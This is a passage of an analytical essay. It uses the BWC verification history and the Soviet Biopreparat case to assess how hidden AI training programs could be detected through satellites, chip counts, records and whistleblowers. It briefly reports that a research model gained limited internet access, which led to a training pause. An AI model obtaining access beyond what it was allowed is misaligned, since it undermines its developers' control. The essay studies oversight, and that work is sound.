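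The experts assessed how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They agreed that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying. Some combinations would be more effective than the same measures used separately, for example because a declaration gives an inspector something to check. Britain reported on a practice inspection of a pharmaceutical pilot plant, and the Netherlands and Canada reported on one at a large vaccine facility. All three governments said that the access had not compromised commercial secrets.

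VEREX concluded that the measures "could be useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence". That was a thin result for two years' work, but the group had to agree by consensus and Russia was entitled to take part. The first session ended on April 10, 1992, the day before Yeltsin outlawed the Soviet program. Russia had admitted the violation a year before the experts finished, but their findings do not mention it. Many of the experts must have had the case in mind, but its influence on VEREX can only be inferred.

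### What inspectors found in Iraq

Meanwhile, UN inspectors were putting verification to a much tougher test in Iraq, where the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was sent after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy the country's banned weapons. Some of its members knew the Soviet program firsthand. David Kelly, who took part in the visits to Russia, was also a chief inspector in Iraq.

Iraq's program employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, compared with some 65,000 in the Soviet Union. Smithson describes how poorly American intelligence understood the Iraqi program. Before the Gulf War, analysts had not identified Al Hakam, an isolated and heavily guarded desert site, as the main production plant, so bombers did not attack it. They destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the program and 19 storage bunkers that did not contain the weapons.

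Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in secret and disguised its Al Hakam plant as a maker of pesticide and protein. Its scientists had to sign a paper accepting execution if they talked. Some inspectors suspected from their first visit that the Iraqis were lying. The inspectors could order photographs from American U-2 aircraft, and the photo analysts interpreted these better after inspectors described to them how the buildings looked from the ground. They also checked purchase records. The former American ambassador James Leonard later recalled that when inspectors asked about a purchase ten times larger than any civilian need, Iraqi officials said somebody had added a zero by mistake. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents, and Al Hakam was demolished the next year.

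Smithson thinks the inspections in Iraq disproved the belief that biological inspections cannot work. They did show that such inspections can work, but under conditions that no ordinary treaty would provide. Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors kept coming back for years. Even so, they needed about four years to get Iraq to admit to a program less than a hundredth the size of the Soviet one.

Iraq also showed the risk of relying on intelligence alone. In 2002 the American agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological program, larger than before the 1991 war. The claim that it had mobile production units came from one defector, code-named Curveball. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no active program and no credible evidence of the mobile units. Pasechnik was also a defector who described hidden laboratories, but Western visitors to the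 Soviet institutes saw things that supported his account, while nobody confirmed Curveball's before the war.

### The protocol

In September 1994 the BWC's members agreed to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) reports that the mandate allowed for "possible verification measures", which were to be as non-intrusive as possible. Tóth also chaired these talks, which began in 1995 while the trilateral visits to Russian sites were ending in deadlock.

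In the protocol negotiations, Russia insisted on precise definitions of the terms in the BWC's main ban, including "biological weapons". The Arms Control Association reports that Western delegations saw this as an attempt to undermine the protocol. Russia had a reasonable argument, since VEREX had also found that many measures would need agreed lists. But the ban is broad because it depends on purpose, and a state that wanted to cheat could have used any fixed definition to work out what to avoid.

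By 2001 the negotiators had a draft of 343 pages full of disputed wording, which Tóth replaced with a compromise text of 218 pages. It had three main parts:

- Each member would declare its biological defense work, its high-containment laboratories, its work with listed agents and its relevant production plants every year.
- Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random. The hosts could decide how much to show them.
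- A member that suspected a violation could request an investigation of a particular site, or of a suspicious outbreak or release. The other members would vote on whether it went ahead.

The Soviet program would probably have survived the declarations and random visits, because Biopreparat's plants had real products to declare and its managers were experienced at hosting visitors. The investigations would have been a greater threat. In 1990, with Pasechnik's information, Britain could have named the Leningrad institute and asked for a vote on an investigation, which the Soviet Union could not have vetoed as it could in the Security Council. Soviet officials would also have had less time to clean up than the months they got. Inspectors might still have come home suspicious but without proof, as they did in 1991.

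### One hearing, two lessons

The clearest evidence of how American officials used the Soviet case is Christopher Shays's opening remarks at a congressional hearing on July 10, 2001. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002), Shays, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said three things had "amplified demands for more tangible means to monitor" the Biological Weapons Convention: the disclosure of a vast Soviet arsenal, Iraq's weapons programs and the interest of terrorists.

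Edward Lacey, a State Department official responsible for verification, also cited the Soviet Union and Iraq, but in support of the opposite view. He argued that the BWC bans purposes, that usually only people inside a program can say what its purpose is, and that biological plants have no distinctive outward features. An international body could therefore neither list all the relevant sites nor learn what they were for. He said national intelligence could, and offered as proof the violations that the United States had established in both countries "after years of compiling intelligence information".

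American intelligence concluded early that both the Soviet Union and Iraq had programs. But it overlooked Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet institute director, defected, and it took UN inspectors to find out what Al Hakam was. Lacey was right about the need for insiders but wrong to treat them as a substitute for inspections. Moscow could deny Pasechnik's account as long as outsiders could not inspect the sites, and the visitors of 1991 depended on what he had said.

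Leonard, who had worked on the BWC negotiations in 1970 and 1971, gave the best reply. He agreed that the protocol could not detect cheating with high confidence, but he asked the committee to consider the cheat's position. A government planning a secret program would have to worry that a cleanup might miss something or that a defector might prompt an inspection, and it would probably overestimate what the Americans knew. He added that inspectors check compliance with the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties reasonably well, even though those treaties also depend on purpose and cover dual-use technology, but he admitted that biology was much harder. He too brought up the Soviet case, calling the former Soviet Union the most dangerous reservoir of biological weapons expertise in the world.

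The Soviet case gives little support to Leonard's argument about deterrence, though the argument is sound. Soviet leaders cheated when they faced no inspections, so nobody can tell whether the prospect of inspections would have deterred them. The closest evidence is the Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy the stocks before chemical weapons inspectors arrived and keep everything else, which suggests that inspections would have made the program smaller and better hidden.

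### The American refusal and the replies to it

Fifteen days after the hearing, the American negotiator rejected the draft protocol in Geneva. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) said that the United States could not support it "even with changes". He said it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and business secrets at risk.

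Mahley's main argument was that inspectors would see only a small fraction of the relevant facilities. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed constantly. The protocol would cover an "almost randomly-selected" part of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that part. As a hypothetical example, if a country declared 500 of its 10,000 relevant facilities and inspectors visited 50 of those, they would see 0.5 percent of the total in a year. Most visits would also go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be cheating.

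The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for many of the negotiators, was easier to verify because only a limited number of plants make the chemicals needed for chemical weapons, and those plants have recognizable equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself, unlike an undeclared biology laboratory. Mahley also feared for the American biological defense program, the largest that any participant had described, and for companies whose rivals might learn their production methods or profit from a false accusation. According to him, even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful, accurate or complete information.

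Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a "huge mistake based on illogical assessments". Graham Pearson had run Britain's chemical and biological defense establishment and had been a British expert at VEREX, so he knew what defense laboratories had to protect. He and his colleagues had argued that the draft was designed to capture the most relevant facilities, so the declared sites were not a random sample. They had also stressed that the negotiators aimed to build confidence gradually by making activities more transparent, and had never set out to write a "verification" protocol.

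This weakens Mahley's calculation, but a cheating state would still choose which sites to declare, and it would have the most reason to leave out the most relevant ones. The Americans had a weaker case on commercial secrets. The practice inspections reported to VEREX had not exposed any, and Mahley had told the hearing that no official American trials had taken place at drug companies, which were reluctant to let their competitors see the results.

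Mahley did not mention the Soviet Union in his objections to inspection. The Soviet case may still have affected the decision in two ways, though neither was among the stated reasons. Lacey's testimony suggests that it had confirmed his department's belief that cheating on biological weapons could be detected only through intelligence. The Russian visits to Pfizer in 1994 had also alarmed the American drug industry, which Washington consulted throughout the protocol talks. But the basic American position dated back at least to 1971, when Kissinger told Nixon that verification would have to be extraordinarily intrusive to work.

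Mahley later gave a less flattering account, writing in 2010 reflections quoted by Dando and Whitby that the protocol "was never a priority objective for senior political leadership" in Washington. American agencies had studied other countries' proposals closely enough to criticize them, but had not worked out alternatives. The protocol might have failed anyway, since some delegations were holding out for the end of Western export controls. When Washington declared the draft beyond repair, it said it still intended to develop other ideas for strengthening the treaty.

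### Why inspections are hard to agree on

One theory from political science helps explain this history. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's defenses that its rival is tempted to attack it.

They model a state that might arm in secret and a rival that rewards it for not doing so. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

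*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

The left side is what a cheat risks losing. *S* is the surplus that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the rival funds the reward from it. The cheat loses this surplus if its effort succeeds and so becomes visible (with probability *λ* in each period), or if it has not yet succeeded but the rival detects it (with probability *τ*). The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *G* is the gain from becoming armed and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor *δ*, slightly below 1, gives less weight to the future.

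In an invented example where *δ* is 0.9, *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 2, *G* is 5 and *k* is 0.1, the temptation is worth 0.8 and the deal needs a detection chance of at least 0.31. If satellites and spies provide a chance of only 0.1, the left side is about 0.5 and the deal fails.

Inspections could raise the chance of detection to 1, but the inspectors might also learn enough to make an attack on their hosts more attractive. The rival would then want more in return for keeping the peace, and the surplus available to reward honesty would shrink, say from 2 to 0.5. The left side would be only 0.45, so the deal would fail again despite certain detection.

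Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as their example. They argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use them to help overthrow him, not because he was hiding weapons. That may be right for the later years, but until 1995 Iraq was also hiding a biological program. Russia's refusal to open military institutes in the 1990s is similarly ambiguous. It could have protected ordinary military secrets or a forbidden program, and would have looked the same to an outsider either way. When the United States refused in 2001, the secrets at stake were those of drug companies and defense laboratories, so the model fits that case only if "security" includes them.

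Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 kinds of military technology on two scales to explain why the problem is worse for some than for others. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, judging by a technology's physical features, how it is developed, where it is deployed and how fast a civilian version can be converted. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across.

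| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range ballistic missiles) | Inspections expose too much, but states need fewer of them (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | States need intrusive inspections, but can usually tolerate them (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail (drones, cyber weapons, space weapons) |

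Vaynman and Volpe write that military and civilian uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish. Mahley's count of thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of American facilities suggests that the technology was also widely integrated by 2001, which would put it in or near the dead zone. The Soviet case shows that a government can push a technology in that direction on purpose, as Biopreparat did by mixing weapons work with civilian production. Inspectors looking for the weapons work would have had to ask for access to a whole civilian industry.

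Neither theory implies that failure is inevitable. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is one of several influences. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to the book's New Books Network page. Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse fit that argument well. The West gained access to Soviet laboratories during those years and lost much of its chance to see more once Russian politics had settled.

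### Signs of a covert program

If inspectors cannot go everywhere, someone has to decide where they should look. In 2025, Smithson compared the Soviet and Iraqi programs to identify signs that might reveal a hidden one. She suggests that analysts study the society scientists work in, the government's motives, how it organizes research, the level of science and safety, and military doctrine, as well as anything visible from outside.

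Her comparison points to several warning signs. Both governments were authoritarian, and scientists who objected had nowhere to turn. Iraq had already used chemical weapons, which suggested that it might want biological ones. The visitors to Russia in the 1990s saw hardened buildings and more safety containment than the stated work required. Serguei Popov, a former Soviet weapons scientist, noticed that his old colleagues were publishing only a few poor papers and took this as a sign that the old secrecy was back.

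She also warns analysts not to expect a foreign program to look like their own country's. A 1965 American intelligence study did not label the Soviet island in the Aral Sea a biological test site, partly because it was not laid out like American proving grounds. Iraq's program was crude and unsafe, and some of its choices made little military sense, so an analyst looking for modern equipment and a sensible war plan could have missed it.

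These signs are more useful for ranking states by suspicion than for proving that any of them has a weapons program. Many authoritarian states have no known biological weapons program, and the United States, Britain, France and Canada all had one before the BWC. A drop in publications may only mean that funding has run out. In Iraq, one site that produced biological agents was a civilian plant with no unusual security.

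Smithson's most practical advice is that intelligence agencies should talk to former inspectors, safety specialists and the technicians who install laboratory equipment around the world, and go back to the former weapons scientists. The agencies did not always make good use of the scientists available to them. One American scientific adviser dismissed Alibek's account of the most advanced Soviet work as "sheer fantasy". Popov says that intelligence officials did not question him until eight years after he reached the United States.

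*The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding) proposes turning such signs into a score. Assessors would rate a facility from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the ratings. A facility in the worst tier could face an international investigation. Nobody would have to prove what the facility's owners intended, and a poor score would not be an accusation.

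The averaging is a weakness because a well-run institute that scored 1 on the first three counts but refused all outside scrutiny would average 1.75, close to the tier for work that is probably peaceful. A competent secret program might look like that. Secrecy should count for more than untidy paperwork, especially at a site where other evidence already points to weapons.

### Russia's laboratories and the talks since 2022

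The United States still does not accept that Russia has given up the Soviet program. In two official assessments that Smithson summarizes, it repeated its concern in 2020 that Russia had kept an offensive program, complaining that Moscow had reported "nothing new to declare" every year since 1992, and concluded in 2025 that Russia was "extensively modernizing" sites inherited from the Soviet program. One of them is a military institute near Sergiyev Posad, which was called Zagorsk when Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing there in May 1990. Commercial satellite photographs that The Washington Post published in October 2024 showed new buildings under construction at the institute.

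The construction is real, but its purpose is uncertain. Russian decrees have given this institute and others the task of preparing the country for biological threats. The BWC permits that work, which would also require new high-containment laboratories. Outsiders have never been inside the main military institutes. The public can see the buildings and read the accusation but cannot examine the secret evidence, roughly as in 1986, when the Defense Intelligence Agency published its booklet. The Soviet precedent is a good reason to take the accusation more seriously this time, though yellow rain and Iraq are reasons to ask for the evidence.

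Russia has meanwhile made an accusation of its own, that the United States was backing biological weapons programs in Ukraine. The UN Security Council discussed it in 2022, and other governments rejected it as disinformation. Routine inspections might have made such accusations easier to answer, but American critics of the protocol rarely considered this benefit.

The deadlock over verification began to ease in 2022, when the United States said at the BWC's review conference that members should explore what might be effective, "yes, including possible verification measures". The conference set up a working group that could consider any subject, including legally binding measures. Its members have disagreed over whether to aim for a binding system or for smaller practical steps. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological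 Weapons Convention?*, the group held its seventh session in December 2025 and had produced only draft reports, which recommended a further working group on compliance and verification. The members scheduled four meetings for 2026.

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. The Georgetown article suggests starting with a one-year voluntary trial, in which software would compare countries' declarations with budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. The comparison might show that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or that a country had begun to buy unusual equipment. Human analysts would review each lead, and governments could then ask for an explanation under Article V.

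The software would have little data on the countries that matter most. In 2025, 113 countries submitted declarations, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. A system that used only public data would examine the most open countries most closely. A government could also give it false information.

Trump's AI system would probably not have uncovered Biopreparat. The Soviet declarations of 1987 and 1988 were misleading about the work that mattered, the Ministry of Trade bought equipment in secret, and the institutes had genuine civilian products. At best, software might have picked out some odd patterns and given London and Washington better questions to ask before 1989, but they would still have had no right under the treaty to inspect the sites. Smithson supports using AI to read satellite images but thinks the BWC will still need inspections even if Trump's system proves useful.

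## What the case implies about hidden AI programs

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a group of former heads of state, scientists and Nobel laureates called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviors that no country would allow. On its website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the campaign argues that rivals can reach such agreements. It cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the BWC, which both date from the Cold War, as "proving that cooperation is possible despite mutual distrust and hostility."

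Critics soon pointed out that the Soviet Union had signed the BWC and violated it. The organizers replied that they knew this, which was why their text mentioned verification and enforcement. They have since added the Chemical Weapons Convention to their list of precedents because its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. They also want a technical body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But their list still cites the BWC without mentioning the Soviet violation.

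The BWC proves that hostile governments can sign a ban, but it is poor evidence that a ban restrains them, because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and the Soviet Union was expanding its program. The INF Treaty would be a better example for the campaign, since both sides destroyed missiles they would otherwise have kept and let inspectors watch.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the BWC and four other arrangements covering nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons and exports. It concludes that the BWC failed to detect the Soviet program because the treaty relied on self-reporting, and that an AI agreement will need strong verification, perhaps including inspections at short notice. The paper repeats the claim that the Soviet Union had prepared biological agents for intercontinental missiles.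 Leitenberg and Zilinskas rejected that claim, but the paper's conclusion does not depend on it.

Their account of Iran is a reason not to expect too much of inspectors. The IAEA already had the power to inspect nuclear sites when Iran began its secret program. But as with Biopreparat, the inspectors learned where to look from someone else. An opposition group exposed the program in 2002, and the agency then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

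James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, doubts the time is right for any AI agreement. He calls the demand for one "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal." In his view, the major powers would first have to share a sense of the danger and want to deal with it, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He also thinks China might use talks to slow the United States down, and that nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that would last. He would rather add to existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

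Lewis is right that verification would be difficult and that limits could go out of date. But one of his suggestions, a political promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, would add another unverified pledge to a treaty that still has no inspectors.

The Soviet case shows that a large state can run a forbidden program for many years while its leaders offer real concessions elsewhere. It is no evidence that any government or company has a hidden AI program today. No treaty yet limits how large a model anyone may train, so a secret training project would not break a treaty as the Soviet program did. The comparison is useful mainly for judging which kinds of concealment would be easier with AI and which would be harder.

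### What outsiders can measure at a data center

Biopreparat's plants looked like drug factories. A large AI cluster is harder to disguise because it needs many thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) therefore places AI compute, the computing power used to train and run models, somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Outsiders can spot an AI cluster more easily than a weapons laboratory, but they cannot easily tell what it is doing.

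An estimate from November 2026 shows how much they can learn. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI used satellite photographs and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, noted their type and size, and calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate the power available to the computers inside.

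The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. The north zone had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it probably did not hold powerful AI chips. They estimated a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings in the other two zones. Colored traces around the fans in one photograph showed that the fans were turning, and another photograph seemed to show water vapor above a tower. Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were already running.

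The photographs could not show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred their number from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip went into use four months after its sale. They arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal in performance to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common standard of comparison. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the top of the range is about an eighth.

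A fourfold range is wide, but far narrower than the gap between the estimates of how much anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk. The Horinger estimate is precise enough to rule out the site being a secret rival to Colossus 2.

But Horinger was built openly, so outsiders knew where to point a satellite. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) begins in October 2023, when workers started clearing the land after an official ceremony, and it relies on a local government announcement for the status of the fourth building. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months after the clearing began. The United States took longer than that to spot the radar at Krasnoyarsk by satellite, even though the radar looked far more unusual.

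*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, reaches a similar conclusion. Overhead photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding an unknown one, because the buildings may look too ordinary and small data centers can occupy existing commercial premises. In one successful case the study describes, photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Public complaints followed, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. Local people had already known about the site and had a permit to compare with the photographs.

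Counting chips is another way to estimate hidden capacity, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but the counts have gaps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, nearly half of what Epoch AI thinks Horinger has cost so far. Researchers could at least estimate the size of the smuggling from trade statistics, but that estimate does not show which building the chips ended up in.

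### Why the footprint may shrink

The amount of hardware needed for a given ability will probably fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The summary of that work, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), gives the example of a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

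These prices are for running finished models, not training new ones, and they don't directly measure hardware. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, which would exaggerate the early fall in cost. They also find that the decline slows from about 75-fold a year at first to about fivefold a year after two years.

Even a much slower decline would matter for verification. Suppose some worrying task now takes all of Horinger's capacity, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, and the hardware it needs falls only threefold a year. After three years the task would take the equivalent of 3,000 H100s, and analysts could no longer rely on the size of the cooling plant to reveal it.

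This affects some kinds of hidden program more than others. A government secretly trying to build the world's most capable model would still need an enormous cluster, because its rivals would be using theirs, but a government that wanted one particular dangerous ability could wait until a modest data center was enough. An agreement based on the size of training runs would therefore make the first program easier to detect than the second. Daley similarly argues that more efficient training could let a state obey a limit and still produce what the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without any new training run.

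### Cover that needs no false story

The Soviet Union gave its weapons plants real civilian products, but inspectors could still find features that civilian production did not explain, such as test chambers and buildings hardened against attack. A data center training a secret model might have no such features, because the same chips can also serve paying customers. Its owner could describe the building, the staff and the electricity bill accurately and conceal only the work the chips were doing.

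Any large commercial cluster could be switched to a forbidden training run, much as Biopreparat's standby plants could be switched to making weapons, but the switch would involve changing software rather than refitting a factory. An agreement that restricted training runs but not chips would have the same weakness as the Politburo's 1986 plan to destroy the weapons stocks but keep the means of replacing them. Restricting the chips would be safer, but it would also take computing power away from hospitals, companies and universities.

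*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping AI chips in data centers that do no other heavy computing and are away from sensitive military sites. Inspectors could learn something from a building's total power use, and they would be less likely to see unrelated secrets. Supporters think the proposal could be ready in one or two years. But armed forces and intelligence agencies want AI too, and some will want it on their own premises. A refusal to move the chips would be as hard to interpret as Russia's refusal to open its military institutes in the 1990s.

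Inspectors could also look for spending that makes no sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. UN inspectors in Iraq treated oversized purchases as a similar clue. Other suggestions include cameras in data centers, records from the firms that supply their specialized parts, and visits during construction to check for hidden rooms. These checks would work best against large sites. Developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which makes all of these checks harder.

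### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint technical office would compare these with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested cheating, the office could ask for a controlled visit. The treaty would give each side warning of the other's activities but would not restrict them.

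Some of the monitoring could happen inside the chips, which might confirm how their owners had used them without revealing training details. Fermenters have no comparable way to confirm what was grown in them. But this monitoring would cover only the chips included in the system. The Soviet declarations of 1987 and 1988 were most misleading about the sites and purposes they left out, and a chip-based system could have the same gap.

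Daley's main worry is that preventing spying and verifying compliance will interfere with each other. A state that fears spying will limit what inspectors may see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians in the rival state can then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. AI makes this worse because it can extract secrets from data that looks harmless, including stored data that nobody can interpret yet. He suggests that the parties test in advance what each inspection method reveals beyond whether a state is complying, and let the inspected side check what the inspectors keep.

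The history of the BWC supports his view of the politics. Inspection methods that better protected business secrets might have weakened the US objection in 2001 that the protocol put those secrets at risk. They would have helped less in Russia, where Biopreparat's managers were hiding a violation and had no reason to accept even a method that revealed only whether they were complying.

His treaty would also depend on both countries valuing a warning more than secrecy. If the country leading in AI believes that a short lead will become permanent, it has little reason to warn anyone. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the technology. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia stopped nuclear inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty that provided for them the following year, citing Western support for Ukraine.

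### Less time, and leaders who may not know

Biopreparat had existed for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected. Britain and the United States then took seven months to protest and another eight to get experts into four institutes. The delay helped the Soviet side clean up, but the buildings remained and most of what Pasechnik had said about them was still true. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the cost of a given AI ability would fall about 25-fold in those 15 months, so a defector's description of an AI project could be badly out of date before the two governments protested.

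A trained model is also easier to preserve than a factory. Workers could dismantle the plant at Stepnogorsk, but a model is a computer file that somebody may have copied before inspectors arrive. Daley argues that an agreement that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning." Monitoring during training is therefore much more useful than an inspection afterward. A project violating the agreement would also have to keep buying new chips to stay close to the most advanced developers, and every purchase could leave evidence.

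Secrecy inside governments may be the most neglected part of the comparison. When the ambassadors protested in 1990, Gorbachev asked the man in charge of the military industries for a report and received a selective one. A president who signed an AI agreement could be misled in a similar way. Officials might negotiate in good faith while an agency they did not control continued a banned program, and foreign experts who met those officials would find them convincing because they were sincere.

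Private companies own the leading AI models in the United States, a complication the Soviet Union did not have. The US government could therefore be poorly informed without anyone in it lying. The records in Daley's scheme would help even if no foreigner read them, because national law would require companies to produce them. They would give the government a source of information that Gorbachev lacked on Biopreparat.

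### What AI companies keep to themselves

Most of what AI companies conceal is legal, and some of it is prudent. A company may hold back a model because it is unfinished or unsafe. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

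Still, the public often learns what an unreleased model can do only when its owner decides to show it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Outsiders could check the mathematics, but they could not have known beforehand that such a model existed. A company may also be using a model that it keeps from customers. OpenAI treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages. Judging the state of AI by the products on sale would be a mild version of the mistake that visitors to Leningrad made in 1989, when they judged Soviet military biology by the one institute they saw.

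Training pauses are harder still to check. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. A satellite would have done little to confirm the pause, because the same chips could have been doing other work. Reagan made a similar complaint about the halt in construction at Krasnoyarsk. If governments ever agree to pause training together, they will need the companies' internal records, or monitoring on the chips, to know that the others have stopped.

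Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

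Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the evidence that would best convince outsiders may also be the most useful to a competitor. Coe and Vaynman describe the same dilemma between states. But readers cannot tell from a redacted page whether the company removed a trade secret, something embarrassing or both. They have to trust METR, much as the public in 1980 had to trust the few people to whom the CIA had shown its evidence on Sverdlovsk.

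There are grounds for trusting METR, which saw the unredacted material. No visitor to a Soviet institute in the 1980s had comparable access. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The main weakness is that METR relied on Anthropic's cooperation, so the public can learn little from this kind of arrangement about companies that are unwilling to be examined.

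### Employees who speak out

Unlike the Soviet program's scientists, employees of American AI companies can turn to a free press, independent courts and elected legislators. California gives some of them extra protection under SB 53, its law on advanced AI, which has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) lists whistleblower protections among SB 53's requirements, along with published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 15 days.

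The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. It also would not help an engineer in a foreign military laboratory, whose position would be much closer to Pasechnik's.

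A dispute at OpenAI shows why the choice of recipient matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

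The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public facts do not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about information while raising a real concern, and a company can enforce such a rule for proper reasons and still frighten other staff. Treating the firings as a sign of a hidden program would be a mistake. Lederberg's argument that prosecuting Mirzayanov would confirm his story does not apply here, because nobody doubts that OpenAI has confidential information, and having it is lawful. The three researchers also remained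 free and could speak to reporters immediately. Even so, colleagues who saw them fired may now be slower to contact an outside evaluator, and such contacts matter greatly when remote monitoring reveals so little.

### How likely is an insider to expose a secret project?

The Soviet case offers a crude way to put a number on this. Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers, and in its first 15 years only Pasechnik exposed it decisively. That is one disclosure in 9,000 × 15 = 135,000 person-years. Now imagine a secret AI project that employs 500 people for three years, or 1,500 person-years. If each person is equally likely to talk at any time, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's, the chance of at least one decisive disclosure is

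1 − *e*^(−1,500/135,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1 percent. On this figure, a government could expect to keep the project secret.

But most of the 9,000 could not have exposed the program, because they knew only their own part of it. Suppose that just 500 of them knew enough to do what Pasechnik did. There would then have been one disclosure in 7,500 person-years, and the chance for the AI project would be

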